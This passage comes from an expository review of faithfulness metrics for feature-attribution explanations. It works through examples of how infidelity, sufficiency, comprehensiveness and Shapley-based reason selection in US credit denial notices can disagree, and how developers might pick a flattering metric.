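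Hedström and colleagues also added noise strong enough to change the prediction, which should lower the scores. They averaged the results of both tests into one number. A measure that always returned the same scores would get 0.5, because it would be perfectly stable under weak noise but would not respond to strong noise at all. Faithfulness Correlation did no better, with 0.48 on ImageNet, so the average is a poor guide by itself. They point out that even a perfect result would show only that a measure was reliable, not that it measured faithfulness.

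They argue that measures of the same property are more alike than Tomsett et al. and Gevaert et al. found. But they compared how the measures responded to noise, not how the measures ranked explanations. Two measures can be equally stable under noise and still rank explanations in opposite orders.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) suggests choosing measures by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. But estimating this probability requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, and that can require the definition in dispute. In the earlier model 6abc + 3d, suppose that the Shapley ranking, which puts d first, is the faithful one. No other ranking beats it on insertion, but on deletion it scores 2.625, exactly the average for a random ranking. Insertion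 then looks diagnostic and deletion looks useless, but only because we assumed that the Shapley ranking is faithful.

### A common form for the measures

To show where the measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by three choices:

1. Comparisons: which altered inputs the tester gives the model.
2. Assessment: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
3. Combination: how the tester turns the separate assessments into one score.

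They then rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows three, where R is the selected set of features, φ holds the attribution scores and I is a random change to the input. Infidelity and sufficiency have their signs reversed so that higher values are better for every measure.

| Measure | Altered input | Assessment | Combination |
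| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | x − I | −( f(x) − f(x − I) − φ · I )² | Average over draws of I |
| Comprehensiveness | x without R | f(x) − f(x without R) | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | R alone | f(R alone) − f(x) | Only one comparison |

The measure in each row tests a different claim: that the scores predict each change in output, that the output depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to support the output. AOPC makes the same measurement as comprehensiveness but averages it over many altered inputs, while the prediction gap measures the size of the change in output regardless of direction.

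Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four features for which these three measures each choose a different explanation. The output is 20 with all features present. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, keeping 2 and 3 gives 7, keeping 3 and 4 gives 6, and keeping 1 and 4 gives 5. The table uses the original signs.

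| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For the first row, keeping features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them leaves 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Infidelity is 0 because the scores equal the four single-feature drops.

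Every number here is exact, so more careful measurement wouldn't make the measures agree. The example relies on strong interactions between features. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12, yet features 1 and 2 together produce an output of only 1. The example shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are in trained models.

### Is faithfulness an incomplete requirement?

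Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these measures differ mostly because they measure different quantities. They argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A list of features doesn't make a definite claim. If a lender's explanation lists "income and savings", it could mean that the refusal depended on them, that they were enough to cause it, or that they contributed more than other factors. Whether the list is faithful depends on which meaning someone chooses, and that choice must be based on what people will use the list for. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described faithfulness as "vague and incomplete".

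This argument is convincing for the measures in the framework, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss rival ideas of faithfulness, because the framework includes only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. The eight measures share a standard of accuracy partly because the framework's rules require it. The framework excludes ROAR, which trains new models, and circuit tests that ablate a network's components.

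Suppose two networks give the same output on every possible input but compute it through different components. Any measure in the framework must give an explanation the same score for both. A researcher who wants an explanation to describe the computation could reasonably call it faithful to one network and unfaithful to the other. Knowing how the explanation will be used may help to choose between these two ideas of faithfulness, but they remain different. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to tests of attributions and selected features.

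All three causes of disagreement therefore occur. Sampling more sets of features should make Faithfulness Correlation less erratic, but it can't make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree, and neither of those two measures can be used to decide whether the internal computation matters.

### Which reasons should a refused applicant receive?

Explanations in US credit notices have a fairly specific use. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants improve their position or correct mistakes. The official guidance requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it doesn't require any one method for selecting the reasons, and lenders needn't explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

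Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given to a rejected applicant. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to split the difference in their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest values become the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this ranks notices with a fixed number of reasons in the same way as a version of Faithfulness Correlation, so the procedure implies a particular measure of faithfulness.

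The choice of reference profile can change which reason ranks first, even if the model has no interactions. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use and by 2 for each missed payment. An applicant uses 60% of her limit and has missed two payments. Compared with a borderline approved customer at 50% and one missed payment, her credit use adds 1 and her missed payments add 2. Compared with a very safe customer at 10% and no missed payments, her credit use adds 5 and her missed payments add 4, so credit use becomes the main reason.

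Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application, so the applicant needs to know where she fell short of approval, not of an excellent record. One method in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a much more favourable profile.

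Interactions are harder. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently:

log-odds added = 4 · (short history AND high use) + 3 · (missed payments) + 2.5 · (inquiries)

For an applicant with all four problems, the Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would remove the whole 4 that they add together, which is more than correcting either listed factor would remove. If the credit bureau had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

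The leave-one-out scores are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so a notice based on them would list the two joint factors. But that notice is also flawed, because correcting the second joint factor achieves nothing once she has corrected the first.

| Reasons in the notice | Total Shapley value | Largest fall from correcting one | Fall from correcting both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
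| Short history, high use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Short history, missed payments | 5 | 4 | 7 |

If approval required the log-odds to fall by 6, an applicant who corrected everything on either of the first two notices would still be refused. Correcting everything on a notice would get her approved only if the notice paired one of the joint factors with either missed payments or inquiries.

Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend replacing Shapley values with leave-one-out scores, because an OR rule causes the opposite failure. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 8 if an applicant has a short history, high credit use or both, and the other two factors are unchanged. If an applicant has all four problems, correcting only one of the first two leaves the penalty in place. Both therefore get leave-one-out scores of 0, and a notice based on those scores omits them. Their Shapley values are 4 each, so a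 Shapley notice lists both, and correcting both removes the penalty. The corrections listed in the leave-one-out notice are worth only 5.5.

A third rule is to choose the pair of reasons whose joint correction lowers the log-odds most, which is the pair with the highest comprehensiveness. In both examples, this is the best pair for someone who can correct both factors. In the AND example, however, the rule has to leave out either the short history or the high credit use, although they play the same role. If the error is in the omitted factor, the applicant won't know to check it. A longer notice could name both, or the lender could report them as one joint reason.

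The intended use narrows the choice here, since it favours a reference near the threshold and gives a reason to care about corrections. But it doesn't determine how to treat joint effects, as Shanklin and colleagues say, and they leave the bank's assessment and combination rules for later work.

### Would a fixed definition be better?

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define a correct explanation formally before they propose methods for finding one. That would stop developers from adjusting the definition after seeing the results. But a single definition for every use would have to favour either a factor's share of a joint effect or the effect of correcting that factor, and the credit example gives a reason for each. Researchers can address both concerns by writing a formal definition for each use and fixing it before testing.

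In *Beyond Explainable AI* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and many co-authors, including Haufe, call more broadly for "an overdue paradigm shift" away from current explainable AI. Shanklin and colleagues cite the paper among those that criticise the field's weak theory. That weakness is a good reason to distrust any faithfulness score that comes without a stated claim, but we still need to judge explanations while the law requires lenders to give accurate reasons. A lender could make this easier by using an additive model, for which Shapley values and leave-one-out scores agree, but it would still have to choose a reference.

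The view that context should decide which measure to use also needs testing. Researchers wouldn't need context to choose if they found that the measures agreed after removing noise and using the same baseline. The exact examples show that the measures will still disagree for some models, but they may agree for nearly additive ones.

The view would also fail if people who knew how an explanation would be used still chose very different measures. To test this, researchers could give several auditors the same rules for credit notices and ask each to write down the comparisons, assessment and combination before seeing any explanations. If their measures then ranked the same notices in opposite orders, knowing the context would have done very little to settle which measure to use. Shanklin and colleagues report no such experiment, but their analysis of joint effects suggests that the auditors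 might well disagree.

### Can developers choose a flattering measure?

Developers can choose a measure that favors the explanation they prefer, and they could defend that choice by appealing to context. In one test on a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients explanations that used different baselines. Which baseline scored best depended on k, the number of top features to which the prediction gap adds noise. Examples from the opposite class scored best up to k = 11, a sample of the training data scored best from 12 to 41, and the median scored best above 41. Barr and colleagues note that no theory determines k, so a developer could choose a value first and justify it afterwards.

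When there are many measures, a developer can more easily find one that favors their own method. Suppose ten attribution methods are equally good and eight measures rank them at random, independently of one another. The chance that a given method comes first on at least one measure is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Real measures are neither random nor independent, but a developer could still make a method look better than it is by reporting only the measure on which it does best.

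A measure designed for a particular use can also fail to measure faithfulness. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (Manna and Sett, 2024) studies chest X-ray models trained to protect patients' privacy. After listing the faults of existing faithfulness measures, Manna and Sett propose scoring an attribution method by how similar its explanations are for the private model and an ordinary one when both make the same prediction. This could show whether one model's explanation can stand in for the other's. But an edge detector would get a perfect score, because it produces the same map whichever model made the prediction. Manna and Sett also want a physician to approve each explanation, but physicians can more easily judge whether an explanation makes medical sense than whether it describes the model.

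Shanklin and colleagues ask developers to publish the three choices behind a measure and the reasons for them. Critics could then see, for instance, that a lender had used an unusually favourable reference profile. But a developer could still try several measures and write the justification afterwards. To prevent this, an auditor or regulator could choose the measure, or the developer could register it before running the test.

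Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, which would also make selective reporting harder. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) warns that the measures shouldn't all work the same way. It found that the rank of occlusion, an attribution method, varied as much across faithfulness measures as a random rank would, mainly because occlusion closely matched one of the measures. A comparison limited to measures like that one could have favoured occlusion.

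Averaging the results would be a mistake if the measures test different claims, because the average would hide any conflict between them. In the credit example, a notice might do well on one measure because it names the largest Shapley shares and badly on another because it omits the most useful correction. Reporting both results and judging the notice by the measure that matches its stated claim would be more useful.
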